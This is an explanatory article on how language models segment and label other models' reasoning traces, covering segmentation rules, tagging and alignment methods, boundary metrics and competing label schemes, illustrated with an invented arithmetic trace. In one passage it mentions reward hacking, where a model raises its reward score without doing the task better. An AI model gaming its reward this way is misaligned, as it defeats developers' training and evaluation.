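# Using language models to segment and label reasoning traces

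## What is annotated, and why models do the annotating

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working before its answer, and the text of its working on one problem is called a trace. To annotate a trace, researchers cut it into segments (continuous stretches of text, from a single clause to a paragraph or more) and give each segment a functional label, which is a category for what the segment does in the solution, such as planning, calculating or checking. Psychologists and education researchers did this kind of work by hand for decades, on transcripts of people talking through problems. Since 2025 it has become common to prompt one language model (the annotator model) to annotate traces written by another (the source model).

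### Reasoning models and their traces

Language models wrote out their reasoning before anyone trained them specifically to do so. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers first found that asking a model to think step by step, called chain-of-thought prompting, improved its answers. They then trained models on the models' own written reasoning, and later turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained to favor what earned a reward. Among the reasoning models the paper lists, which include OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5, only DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a published training recipe.

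That recipe, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starts from a precursor called R1-Zero. Its prompt template required the reasoning to go between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Training rewarded the model for using the tags and for giving a correct final answer, which a program could check against the known result or by running test cases. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. As training went on, the responses grew longer and accuracy on AIME 2024 (a US school mathematics competition) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also began to include re-checks and changes of approach, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became frequent.

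No one asked the model for steps, so the trace comes without headings or any agreed unit, and somebody has to find its structure afterwards. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style. R1's traces resemble a person thinking aloud, which makes human categories look natural for them, but some of that resemblance is a style the developers chose.

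Traces are also long. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in responses from 15 models to 100 olympiad-level problems. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B averaged 9,250 and 12,504 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 690. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided traces into segments, mostly sentences or parts of sentences. QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems averaged 455.6 segments.

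An invented trace, far shorter than any of these, is enough to show where the difficulties lie:

> We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50. 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, but I should double-check. 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. So 8 is right. The answer is 8.

### What a segment does, and whether it is right

Much of the research on reasoning steps is about grading them. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, group the many criteria in use into four categories. Groundedness means that a step agrees with the problem as given, so a trace that began "We need the multiples of 6 below 60" would fail. Validity means that the step contains no error of inference or calculation, such as 6×9 = 56. Coherence means that earlier steps have supplied what the step needs, so "now subtract the 3" would fail if no 3 had appeared. Utility means that the step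 helps to reach the correct answer.

A functional label is not an answer to any of these questions. If the trace had contained 6×9 = 56, the sentence would be invalid but still part of a check. "I should double-check" has a clear function but is neither true nor false.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgement. To find out how many steps in their mathematics and science traces were wrong, they asked a model to judge only the segments labelled as reasoning, because a plan cannot be a false inference. They had also linked each segment to the earlier ones it relied on, so they could trace the effects of an error. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A grader that rejected every trace containing an error would therefore discard a good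 deal of sound work. A model produced both the links and the verdicts, and people checked samples, so the decimal places mean little, but annotation errors are less likely to explain the gap between 14% and 80%.

### Process supervision and the other uses of labels

Process supervision means training or checking a model on its steps, not only its answer. The usual tool is a process reward model, a language model with a small extra output layer that scores each step. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two kinds of training data for it: correctness judgements on individual steps, and estimates of how likely the model being supervised is to reach the right answer if it continues from a given step. The estimates require only the known final answer and no human marking. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, or to steer a search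 through possible continuations.

Before the steps in a trace can be labeled, someone has to decide where each one ends. Developers often split traces at sentence ends or blank lines. But the layout of a trace depends heavily on the data used to tune the model, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, so a "step" can be one line of algebra in one model's trace and a whole argument in another's. A process reward model that scores both is scoring different kinds of things. Some groups have responded by prompting a language model to split the traces.

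DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons: at scale these models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, and retraining them takes a lot of computation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from its published report, adds that the developers had tried process reward models early on. They had trouble defining a single small step outside narrow tasks, and they had no dependable way to tell whether a step partway through a solution was correct. The lack of a definition was therefore one obstacle among several, and a better way of dividing traces into steps would not have removed the reward hacking.

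Functional labels can also be used outside training, for example to compare models. In the corpus of Li, Fan and colleagues, exploring (tentative ideas and guesses) made up between 9% and 14% of the open reasoning models' tokens, but under 3% of the standard models' tokens. This comparison requires traces that outsiders can read. For some models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, the researchers could label only the final response, and judged on that alone, o3-mini looks much like a model that does not reason at length.

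Labels also help researchers study overlong reasoning, where a model produces thousands of extra tokens without becoming more accurate. Several training methods shorten traces, and labels can show what kinds of reasoning they remove, which a token count cannot. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs) with shortened versions of the same model. A method called L1 cut the average response from 9,897 tokens to 2,437, and the share of tokens used for checking fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. A method by Arora and Zanette shortened responses less, to an average of 5,312 tokens, with 9.9% used for checking. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) later applied the same categories to its own shortened traces and found the division of tokens nearly unchanged. Its classifier was trained on the labels from the earlier corpus, so any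 systematic mistake in those labels would carry over to the new result.

Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside a model, use labels to select passages for their experiments. To compare a model's internal activity during checking with its activity during calculation, for example, they first have to find the checking passages. Labels are also used in monitoring, which means reading traces for signs of trouble. Lee and colleagues found that steps that received a favourable comment from the source model were correct 78.1% of the time, against 45.6% for steps that received a negative one. Using that signal requires separating the comments from the rest of the trace.

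### From think-aloud coding to annotator models

The method is much older than language models. In a think-aloud study, a participant solves a problem while saying whatever comes to mind, and researchers then code the transcript by assigning its parts to categories or reconstructing the moves it records. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount the method's history in cognitive science in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used it to study reasoning in chess, and think-aloud data informed early computer models of problem solving. Coding took so much training and time that many classic studies had only one or a few participants. Waterman and Newell proposed automating the coding in 1971, but the artificial intelligence of the time was not capable enough. The method fell out of favour in psychology as the field moved to large samples, though education researchers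 continued to use it.

The categories used most directly in work on model traces come from that second tradition. Alan Schoenfeld's *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985) drew on hundreds of hours of recordings of people working on unfamiliar mathematics problems. He divided their sessions into six kinds of episode: reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying. A seventh, monitoring, was added later. He coded function separately from correctness because marking each line of working would have missed a cause of failure. Students often knew the mathematics they needed, but they read the problem, started on the first approach that occurred to them and did not stop to ask whether it was leading anywhere.

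After DeepSeek-R1 made long traces public in January 2025, researchers first analysed them with cruder methods. Some counted words like "wait", while others gave a language model a few examples and asked it which behaviours a trace contained. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, then applied Schoenfeld's scheme to R1's answers to questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. Two of the researchers each labelled five responses using a draft guidebook (the written rules and examples for annotators), revised it where they had found it unclear, and then trained three annotators to do the rest. They collected responses to 1,385 questions. People labelled 38 of them, a total of 3,087 sentences.

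Wurgaft and colleagues measured how long hand coding takes. They recorded people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and turned each transcript into a graph of the moves considered. Two of the researchers each coded 50 trials by hand, taking 8 hours 15 minutes on average, or about ten minutes for a trial that lasted at most three minutes. At that pace, the full set of 4,947 trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74. Its graphs agreed with the human coders' graphs somewhat less than those agreed with each other, and the researchers advise some caution in interpreting Claude's graphs.

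Drawing a graph of moves is slower than choosing one of seven labels, so the 816 hours do not carry over directly. But even at ten seconds per sentence, a practised annotator would need over 1,100 hours to label the 410,991 sentences in the corpus of Li, Fan and colleagues. Measuring agreement would require a second annotator, doubling the total. Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 instead. People first labelled a gold set to serve as the reference for testing annotator models. It contained 7,067 sentences, covering every response to nine of the 100 problems. Four candidate models labelled the same sentences, and the team chose GPT-5 for the full corpus because its labels matched the human ones best. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues took the same approach. They had 31 traces (about 2,100 segments) labelled by hand and used two of Google's Gemini models to label 1,260 traces (247,700 segments). They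 cite cost as the reason nobody checked all of the automatic labels.

In both projects, people labelled less than 2% as much text as the models did. How far the other labels can be trusted depends on how closely the models match people on that small sample, and on whether the sample resembles the rest of the text.

### The example trace, labelled

The table shows one plausible annotation of the invented trace. It uses the eight categories of Li, Fan and colleagues, who added a final-answer label to Schoenfeld's seven.

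| Segment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50. | Read | Restates the problem |
| 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, | Implement | Calculates and draws the result |
| but I should double-check. | Verify | Opens a check |
| 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. | Verify | Carries out the check |
| So 8 is right. | Verify | Judges the result |
| The answer is 8. | Answer | Commits to a final answer |

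The second and third sentences of the trace are the hardest to label. The second has two functions, so the table splits it in two. Annotators who label whole sentences, as Li, Fan and colleagues did, must choose one label for both parts. Even after the split, the label for "but I should double-check" depends on the scheme. Under the guidebook of Li, Zhang and colleagues, this kind of announcement counts as Verify. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also split an almost identical sentence, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", but they class the second part as planning.

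"6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" is difficult for another reason. On its own it is plain multiplication, which would make it Implement, and an annotator can tell only from the preceding words that it checks an earlier result. The guidebook classes equations and calculations as Implement and checks of a result as Verify. But it labels "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" as Analyze, on the grounds that a small arithmetic check inside the working is not a separate stage of verification, so a careful annotator could defend any of the three labels.

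These choices change the totals. If each whole sentence in this trace is a segment, one segment in five is checking when both hard sentences are labelled Implement, and three in five are when both are labelled Verify.

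## How a trace is cut into segments

*TRACES* (2026) compares the methods in use and notes that there is no agreed definition of a reasoning step. Researchers cut traces in one of three ways. Some apply fixed rules to the text, others ask an annotator model to copy out the whole trace with tags inserted, and a few cut the trace roughly by rule and then have a model divide the pieces further.

### Fixed rules

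A simple rule can split a trace into segments without using a model. The most common rule cuts at every blank line (two newline characters in a row). *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a method in which several models look for defects in a trace, reports that the vast majority of earlier work uses this rule. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and cannot alter the text. Reasoning models also write blank lines without being asked.

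There is little evidence that blank lines mark the right boundaries between steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends splitting at blank lines but concedes that explicit validation of any segmentation method remains limited. Its main support is PRM800K, a large dataset in which people graded solutions step by step. But newlines had already divided those solutions into steps, so the grades provide little evidence of where the graders would have put the boundaries.

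*StepWiser* (2025) describes a common failure in which an explanation and its equation end up in separate pieces. *Reasoning Jury* reduces this problem by cutting at a blank line only when the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so an explanation that ends in a colon stays with its equation. A trace with no blank lines, such as the example about multiples of 6, would remain a single piece with or without this rule.

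Splitting the same trace by sentence gives five segments, provided the program doesn't treat the decimal point in 8.33 as a full stop. The second sentence stays whole, even though it serves two functions.

A third kind of rule looks for cue words. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, cut wherever a phrase such as "Wait", "So", "However" or "Let me verify" appeared, and then joined any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. In the example trace the word "so" occurs twice, which gives three pieces:

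1. We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50. 50/6 is about 8.33,
2. so there are 8, but I should double-check. 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54.
3. So 8 is right. The answer is 8.

The first piece has 75 characters, so it joins the second. This leaves one piece with the problem, the calculation and most of the check, followed by a short one with the verdict and the answer. The example is unusually terse, and joining short pieces makes more sense in a real trace, where "First … so …" can be a single argument. Still, the example shows that a cue word marks a turn in the prose, which may not be a change of function.

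Banfi and colleagues tested their rule on 545 traces of a small model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answering graduate-level science questions. They compared the rule's segments with those GPT-5 Mini made from the same traces. Of the rule's segments, 91.5% matched, 8.4% should have been cut further, and fewer than 0.1% were cut too finely. The 91.5% is agreement with another model, which also helped choose the rule's cue words, so it probably overstates the rule's accuracy. The word list also has to be rebuilt for each source model, because it depends on how that model phrases its reasoning.

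The same group had first tried to segment traces without word lists. They converted sentences into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looked for places where the meaning shifted. They tried several algorithms, but none gave stable boundaries. The embeddings often reflected sentence length and recurring connecting words more than the content of the reasoning.

Rules can also be combined. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts at blank lines, then cuts long paragraphs at sentence boundaries next to a cue word, then joins any piece of fewer than 12 words to the one before. This leaves the example trace as one segment, because the only piece it could cut off has eight words ("So 8 is right. The answer is 8.").

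### Tags inserted by an annotator model

An annotator model can use the meaning of the text, and it can cut and label in one pass. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, gave GPT-4o a trace and six labels with one-line definitions. GPT-4o had to return the trace with a tag naming the label before each part and a closing tag after it. The prompt asked for a sentence to be split if it showed more than one behaviour. For the example trace, a reasonable output would be:

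```
["initializing"]We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50.["end-section"]
["deduction"]50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8,["end-section"]
["uncertainty-estimation"]but I should double-check.["end-section"]
["deduction"]6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. So 8 is right. The answer is 8.["end-section"]
```

A program then uses the tags to find which tokens of the original belong to each behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues wanted to study the source model's internal activity at those tokens. They also included the token just before each tagged passage, because that is where the model moves into the new behaviour. If a tag is a few words out of place, this method picks out the wrong activity.

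The prompt ends with an instruction to leave out any "tail that has no annotation". None of the six labels is for a final answer, so GPT-4o could reasonably have dropped "The answer is 8." But the tail would also be missing if the annotator had stopped early, and the output doesn't show which happened.

The method also depends on GPT-4o copying the response exactly. The paper prints one response to a riddle and its annotated copy, and the two texts differ from the second clue onwards. The copy contains sentences about a deforested area and a dry riverbed that are not in the response. The paper does not comment on this. GPT-4o may have rewritten the text, or the appendix may pair two different versions of the response. Comparing the two strings would have revealed the difference in either case.

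Copying errors are to be expected. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that a generative model has no built-in way to refer to part of its input, so it can only write new text, which may not match the original. Models also tend to correct typos, capitalization and even false statements as they copy. Correcting false statements is especially harmful in reasoning traces. If the source model wrote 6×9 = 56 and the annotator copied it as 54, the error would vanish from the data.

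They compare tagging with two other ways of pointing at text:

- **Indexing:** the model gives the start and end positions of each passage. It cannot alter the text, but models count characters badly. Numbering the words in advance helps, at the price of cluttering the input.
- **Matching:** the model quotes only the passages it wants to mark, and a program searches for them. This needs less output, but a quotation may be inexact or may occur several times. In a long trace, "So 8 is right" could easily appear more than once.

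Semin and colleagues also built a version of matching in which the model can only produce words that continue a passage of the input, so every quotation is exact. This version requires control over how the model chooses each token, which users of most commercial models do not have. Across four tasks, including finding names and marking translation errors, tagging was the most robust method, and matching came close with fewer output tokens. None of the tasks used reasoning traces, which are far longer than a sentence or a paragraph of news.

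Most developers rely on firm wording instead. The prompt for *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) compares the job to cutting a string and requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original character for character, which a program can check. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses equally firm wording to require a faithful reconstruction that keeps every repetition and hesitation. But its output format asks for "what the model is doing in this exact moment", which encourages a description rather than a copy. A program could not reliably match a description such as "checks the result by multiplying" to a place in the trace.

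*Reasoning Jury* rejects using a prompted model to cut traces. It objects that the model may change the text and that a second run of the same prompt can divide the trace differently. Even if the model copied the text perfectly, the cuts could still vary between runs.

### ReasoningFlow: rules first, then a model

While building ReasoningFlow, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models to segment whole traces and ran into the copying problem. Often, the returned segments did not match the original text, or some ran to more than 10,000 characters, nearly 60 times the length of the entire example trace. Venhoff and colleagues had limited their source models to 1,000 tokens per response, but ReasoningFlow's traces were often many times longer. With a longer trace, an annotator has more chances to make mistakes and is more likely to stop splitting the text.

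The repair has three stages. In the first, a program cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop and the text after it starts with a capital letter. This keeps a series of equations together even when blank lines separate them.

In the second stage, the annotator model receives each of these chunks and divides it into units, mostly sentences. The prompt requires a sentence to be split further if it combines a plan with its execution ("Let's now find the value of a:" and the calculation), a general fact with an inference that uses it, an assumption with its consequence, or a result with a comment on it. Each of these splits has to fall at a comma, colon or semicolon. The prompt also lists cases to leave whole, such as short headings, a single block of equations, and a conclusion followed by its reason. The model returns the units as a list of strings and is instructed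 to preserve punctuation and newlines exactly.

Some returned units still differ slightly from the original, often in spaces or in the symbols of LaTeX, the notation models use for mathematics. The third stage therefore maps the units back onto the original. Units that match exactly need no further work. For the rest, a program looks for the division of the original that best fits them, using the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

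Suppose the annotator returned units s₁ to sₖ for an original passage x. The program has to cut x into k consecutive pieces, x₁ to xₖ, so that the total

LCS(s₁, x₁) + LCS(s₂, x₂) + … + LCS(sₖ, xₖ)

is as large as possible, where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence. Trying every combination of cuts would take far too long. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving smaller versions of the problem and reusing the answers. If best(i, c) is the highest total for fitting the first i units to the text up to position c, then

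best(i, c) = the maximum, over all earlier positions b, of best(i−1, b) + LCS(sᵢ, the text from b to c).

The paper describes this stage in one sentence, so the formula is one natural way to carry it out. A small case shows how it works, counting words instead of characters to keep the numbers low. Take this part of the example trace:

> 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. So 8 is right.

Suppose the annotator returned "6\*8 = 48 and 6\*9 = 54." and "So 8 is correct." An exact search finds neither. With two units, there is only one cut to place:

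| Cut in the original | Words shared with the first unit | Words shared with the second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| before "54." | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| after "54." | 5 | 3 | **8** |
| after "So" | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| after "So 8" | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The best cut is after "54." The program then stores the original wording of both pieces, so the asterisks and the word "correct" disappear. If the annotator had also dropped "So" from the second unit, cutting before or after that word would give the same total of 7, and the alignment would not show which piece "So" belongs to. Words like "So" and "Wait" often come at boundaries, so such ties would occur where a segment begins.

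Alignment guarantees that the final segments contain the original text, but it does not improve the cuts. If the annotator skips a whole passage, the program still has to attach those words to a neighbouring segment.

### How the cuts compare with human ones

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues compared the automatic boundaries with human ones on their hand-annotated traces. Of the mismatches, 95.6% were one-to-many, meaning that one side divided a sentence the other left whole. The model made an extra cut in 64.2% of these and missed a cut in 35.8%. One-to-many mismatches were so common largely because no segment may be longer than a sentence, so the only real choice is whether to divide each sentence.

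These percentages are shares of the mismatches. The paper doesn't report how often mismatches occurred, so the pipeline could have disagreed with people on one sentence in fifty or one in four. The human baseline is also limited, because one researcher made all the manual boundaries and the other annotators worked from them. Nobody measured how often two people would have cut in the same places, so a second person might also have made some of the extra cuts.

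The researchers conclude that the mismatches have no significant effect on the overall structure of the graph that links the segments. They base this on qualitative inspection and give one example, in which the human divided a segment that the model had left whole. Dividing it added a link between the two halves and kept the other connections. Adding or removing one cut inside a sentence plausibly changes the graph this little in most cases. But the researchers did not compute a score for graphs built on human and on automatic boundaries, and their conclusion does not cover counts of segments or links, which change with every extra cut.

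The other checks could not reveal bad boundaries either, because they did not test the automatic segmentation. In the comparison of candidate annotator models, all the models labelled the human-made segments. The person who later corrected 30 of the automatic annotations was told not to change the segmentation.

### Boundary F1 and WindowDiff

Two standard measures can quantify such disagreements. Both need a reference segmentation and a list of possible cut points. The example trace has seven clauses, and so six possible cut points, if the second sentence counts as three clauses ("50/6 is about 8.33,", "so there are 8," and "but I should double-check."). Joining neighbouring segments that have the same label in the previous section's table gives a reference segmentation with four episodes (Read, Implement, Verify and Answer) and three boundaries.

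Boundary F1 treats each cut as a hit or a miss. Precision is the share of the annotator's cuts that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference cuts that the annotator found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. A cut one clause away from a reference cut scores no better than a cut at the other end of the trace.

WindowDiff, which Lev Pevzner and Marti Hearst proposed in 2002, gives partial credit for near misses. A program slides a window along the text and, at each position, counts the cuts inside it in both versions. The score is the share of positions where the counts differ, so 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. The window is usually half the average length of a reference segment. Here that would be a single clause, which is too short to show the effect, so the table uses a window that covers two neighbouring places and has five positions.

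| Cutting compared with the four episodes | Boundary F1 | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Check starts one clause too early | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Check starts two clauses too late | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Five sentences | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Six segments of the labelled table | 0.75 | 0.6 |

In the first two rows, two of the three cuts are right and the third is misplaced. F1 is the same for both rows, but WindowDiff is twice as high in the row where the misplaced cut is farther from its correct position.

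The last row shows a weakness of both measures. Its six segments give every word the same label as the four episodes do and differ only in splitting the check into three pieces, yet both measures penalize this substantially. The sentence splitter in the row above has the same WindowDiff score, but it joined a calculation to the announcement of a check, so one of the two must get the wrong label. A boundary score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the misplaced cuts separate different functions.

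### What the unit does to a count

The number of steps in a trace can depend heavily on how it is segmented. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that traces from the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 routinely reach 50 to 70 steps under its rules. ReasoningFlow reports an average of 455.6 steps for QwQ on AIME problems, about six to nine times as many. The comparison is rough because the problems may not have been equally hard, but much of the gap probably comes from segmenting by clause rather than by paragraph.

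Some procedures also cap the number of steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts at blank lines and then merges neighbouring segments until at most 100 steps remain, to limit computation. A trace with 350 paragraphs becomes 100 steps of three or four paragraphs each. The prompt in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) allows at most ten steps. With limits like these, the average number of steps per trace is a poor measure of how much reasoning the traces contain, because long traces can't have more steps than the cap allows.

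The way a trace is cut changes each label's share of the segments as well as the totals. In the example trace, checking makes up three of the six segments in the labelled table but one of the four episodes, even though no label has changed. Measured by characters, checking is about 36% of the trace in both cases. Shares of text, like the token shares that Li, Fan and colleagues reported for their corpus, are therefore safer to compare across studies, although they do not help when one segment contains two functions.

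Error rates also depend on how the trace is cut. If the trace had contained the error 6×9 = 56, one sentence in five would be wrong, or one segment in six, or the whole trace if it were cut only at blank lines.

### Boundaries that depend on the labels to come

Where to cut a trace depends on the label scheme. "But I should double-check" needs its own segment if the scheme separates planning from calculation, but not if the researcher only wants to find the final answer. This suggests showing the labels to whoever places the boundaries. Lee, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on conversations between teachers and pupils in *Codebook-Injected Dialogue Segmentation for Multi-Utterance Constructs Annotation*. Annotators often agree on what a teacher is doing, such as guiding a pupil with hints, but disagree on where it starts and stops. Scoring each utterance separately makes this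 look like disagreement about the label.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro divided the conversations, first with general instructions about changes of topic, and then with definitions of the teaching moves added. The second prompt instructed the models to use the definitions only to place boundaries, not to label anything. The models returned a list of numbers identifying the last utterance of each segment, so they did not have to copy the text and could not alter it. The same format would suit a reasoning trace whose sentences a program had already numbered, though it would not allow a boundary within a sentence.

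There were no reference boundaries, so the researchers used existing labels on the single utterances to see how mixed each segment was. Their measure is entropy, scaled so that 0 means that all the labels in a segment are the same and 1 means an even mixture. The table gives the averages without and with the definitions:

| Model and data | Segments per conversation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, online tutoring | 4.90 → 6.30 | 0.349 → 0.286 |
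| Gemini 3 Pro, classroom lessons | 16.62 → 19.53 | 0.598 → 0.566 |
| GPT-5, classroom lessons | 10.86 → 12.54 | 0.616 → 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, online tutoring | 4.47 → 4.53 | 0.384 → 0.391 |

Lee, Vanacore and colleagues conclude that the definitions make segments more consistent, and not simply because the text is cut more finely. Their results leave some doubt about this, since shorter segments tend to be purer whatever the method, and a segment of one utterance has an entropy of zero. The improvement was largest where the number of segments rose by the greatest proportion, and it disappeared where the number hardly changed. The confidence intervals also overlap widely. However, an older method that cuts where neighbouring utterances become less similar reached 0.303 on the tutoring data with only 4.60 segments, so the number of segments cannot be the whole explanation. A fairer test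 would give both prompts the same number of cuts to place.

With the definitions, however, human and model labels differed slightly more within the resulting segments than they had before, in all four comparisons. The researchers suggest that a model applies written definitions more literally than people, who tolerate some vagueness about where a move ends.

Work on reasoning traces often cuts segments with the labels in mind. ReasoningFlow's cutting prompt separates plans from calculations and results from comments, and Venhoff and colleagues' annotator is given all six labels when it cuts. The resulting segments fit the labeling scheme better than paragraphs would, but they are less reusable. Applying a different scheme to the same traces requires either cutting them again or accepting boundaries based on the original scheme's distinctions.

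## How segments are given functional labels

An annotator needs a list of labels to choose from, and most research groups have written their own. The lists differ because the groups wanted them for different purposes.

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to strengthen or weaken particular behaviours by intervening inside a model. From 100 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 100 GPT-4o answers, they identified six behaviours, which they don't claim are a complete taxonomy. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, wanted to know which sentences most influence the rest of a trace. They built on the six behaviours to define eight sentence functions for mathematical problems.

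Li, Fan and colleagues added an Answer label to Schoenfeld's seven episodes because developers train models to give a final answer in a set format. The label separates the final answer from the checking that often comes before it. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues designed ReasoningFlow to judge single steps and trace what each one depends on. It has eight labels for the model's own text, plus Context for anything the user supplied.

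| What the segment does | Six behaviours | Eight sentence functions | Seven episodes plus Answer | ReasoningFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in the problem | **Initializing**: rephrases the task, gives first thoughts | **Problem setup**: parses or rephrases the problem | **Read**: restates the problem | **Restatement**: repeats the problem or an earlier segment, adding nothing |
| Recalls knowledge | **Adding knowledge**: brings in recalled facts | **Fact retrieval**: recalls facts, formulas or problem details without computing | – | **Fact**: knowledge independent of the problem and of earlier segments |
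| Sets a direction | – | **Plan generation**: states or decides on a plan | **Plan**: commits to a strategy | **Planning**: states what to do next |
| Derives something | **Deduction**: draws a conclusion from the current approach | **Active computation**: algebra, calculation and other manipulation | **Analyze**: works out the structure of the problem; **Implement**: carries out the chosen approach | **Reasoning**: infers new content from earlier segments |
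| Tries something out | **Example testing**: makes up examples to test the approach | – | **Explore**: searches tentatively among possible approaches | **Assumption**: a premise that may be false; **Example**: a concrete instance of a general idea |
| Doubts or changes course | **Uncertainty estimation**: states uncertainty; **Backtracking**: changes approach | **Uncertainty management**: confusion, re-evaluation, backtracking | **Monitor**: comments on how the work is going | **Reflection**: gives an opinion on earlier segments |
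| Checks | – | **Self checking**: verifies earlier steps, re-confirms | **Verify**: checks whether a result is correct | – |
| Sums up | – | **Result consolidation**: gathers intermediate results | – | – |
| Answers | – | **Final answer emission**: states the final answer | **Answer**: commits to a final answer | **Conclusion**: an intermediate or final answer to the question |

Labels in the same row overlap but aren't interchangeable. For example, Fact retrieval covers details of the problem as well as outside knowledge, so a sentence that repeats a number from the question is Fact retrieval in one scheme and Restatement in another. Labels can also change between versions of the same scheme. In an earlier version of ReasoningFlow, a sentence that reasoned about a previous step counted as Reasoning, but it now counts as Reflection, so the two versions' totals for Reasoning count different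 things.

In a simpler design, the annotator doesn't label segments, but reads the whole trace and reports only whether a behaviour occurs, or how often. Lee and colleagues put early work by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues in this group, and object that it shows that a behaviour occurs but not how the trace is organised. The design avoids the problem of segment boundaries for yes-or-no questions, but not for counts, because the check in the example trace about multiples of 6 could be one instance of checking or three.

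Researchers also learn little about long traces from a yes-or-no question. In the reasoning models' traces, Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a complete answer. If most traces contain several checks, the answer will be "yes" for almost every trace.

### The example trace under three schemes

The table below gives one plausible labelling of the example trace. The sentence functions apply to whole sentences, so under that scheme the second and third rows would be a single unit.

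| Segment | Seven episodes plus Answer | Eight sentence functions | ReasoningFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50. | Read | Problem setup | Restatement |
| 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, | Implement | Active computation | Conclusion |
| but I should double-check. | Verify | Self checking or Uncertainty management | Planning |
| 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. | Verify | Self checking or Active computation | Reasoning |
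| So 8 is right. | Verify | Self checking or Result consolidation | Reflection |
| The answer is 8. | Answer | Final answer emission | Conclusion |

ReasoningFlow uses Conclusion twice because the label covers every answer the model proposes, including those the model later checks. The three schemes differ most in how they label the checking. Half of the segments count as checking under the episode scheme and none do under ReasoningFlow, which has no label for it. An annotator using the sentence functions could reach either result, depending on how they read the definitions.

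### The role of a sentence or its content

An annotator can label the segment "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" by its role (checking a result) or by its content (multiplication). Lee and colleagues present this choice as a main difference between ReasoningFlow and Thought Anchors. They say Thought Anchors labels every step within a check of the whole solution as self-checking, while ReasoningFlow labels each step by its own meaning.

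ReasoningFlow uses content labels to help find errors. A single label for a whole check would not separate its plans from the calculations that could be wrong. Current process reward models often fail to make this distinction. Between 24% and 51% of the errors they flagged in ReasoningFlow's traces were in Planning or Reflection segments, which by the scheme's definitions cannot be erroneous.

The labels mostly follow content in the first 74 sentences of a labelled trace that Bogdan and colleagues print, so the word "always" is too strong. Their definition of Self checking does cover whole checks, though, and their example of it contains a calculation: "Let me verify: πr² = π×5² = 25π. Correct."

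In one trace, the source model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It gets 20 from a shortcut and 19 from a full conversion, notices the conflict, and works through the conversion again over 18 sentences. GPT-4o, the annotator, labelled only the first of these sentences ("Wait, let me check my calculations again") as Self checking. It labelled ten of the others Active computation and labelled "That seems correct" Result consolidation. It gave the multiplication 6×65536 = 393216 the same label in the original conversion and in the check.

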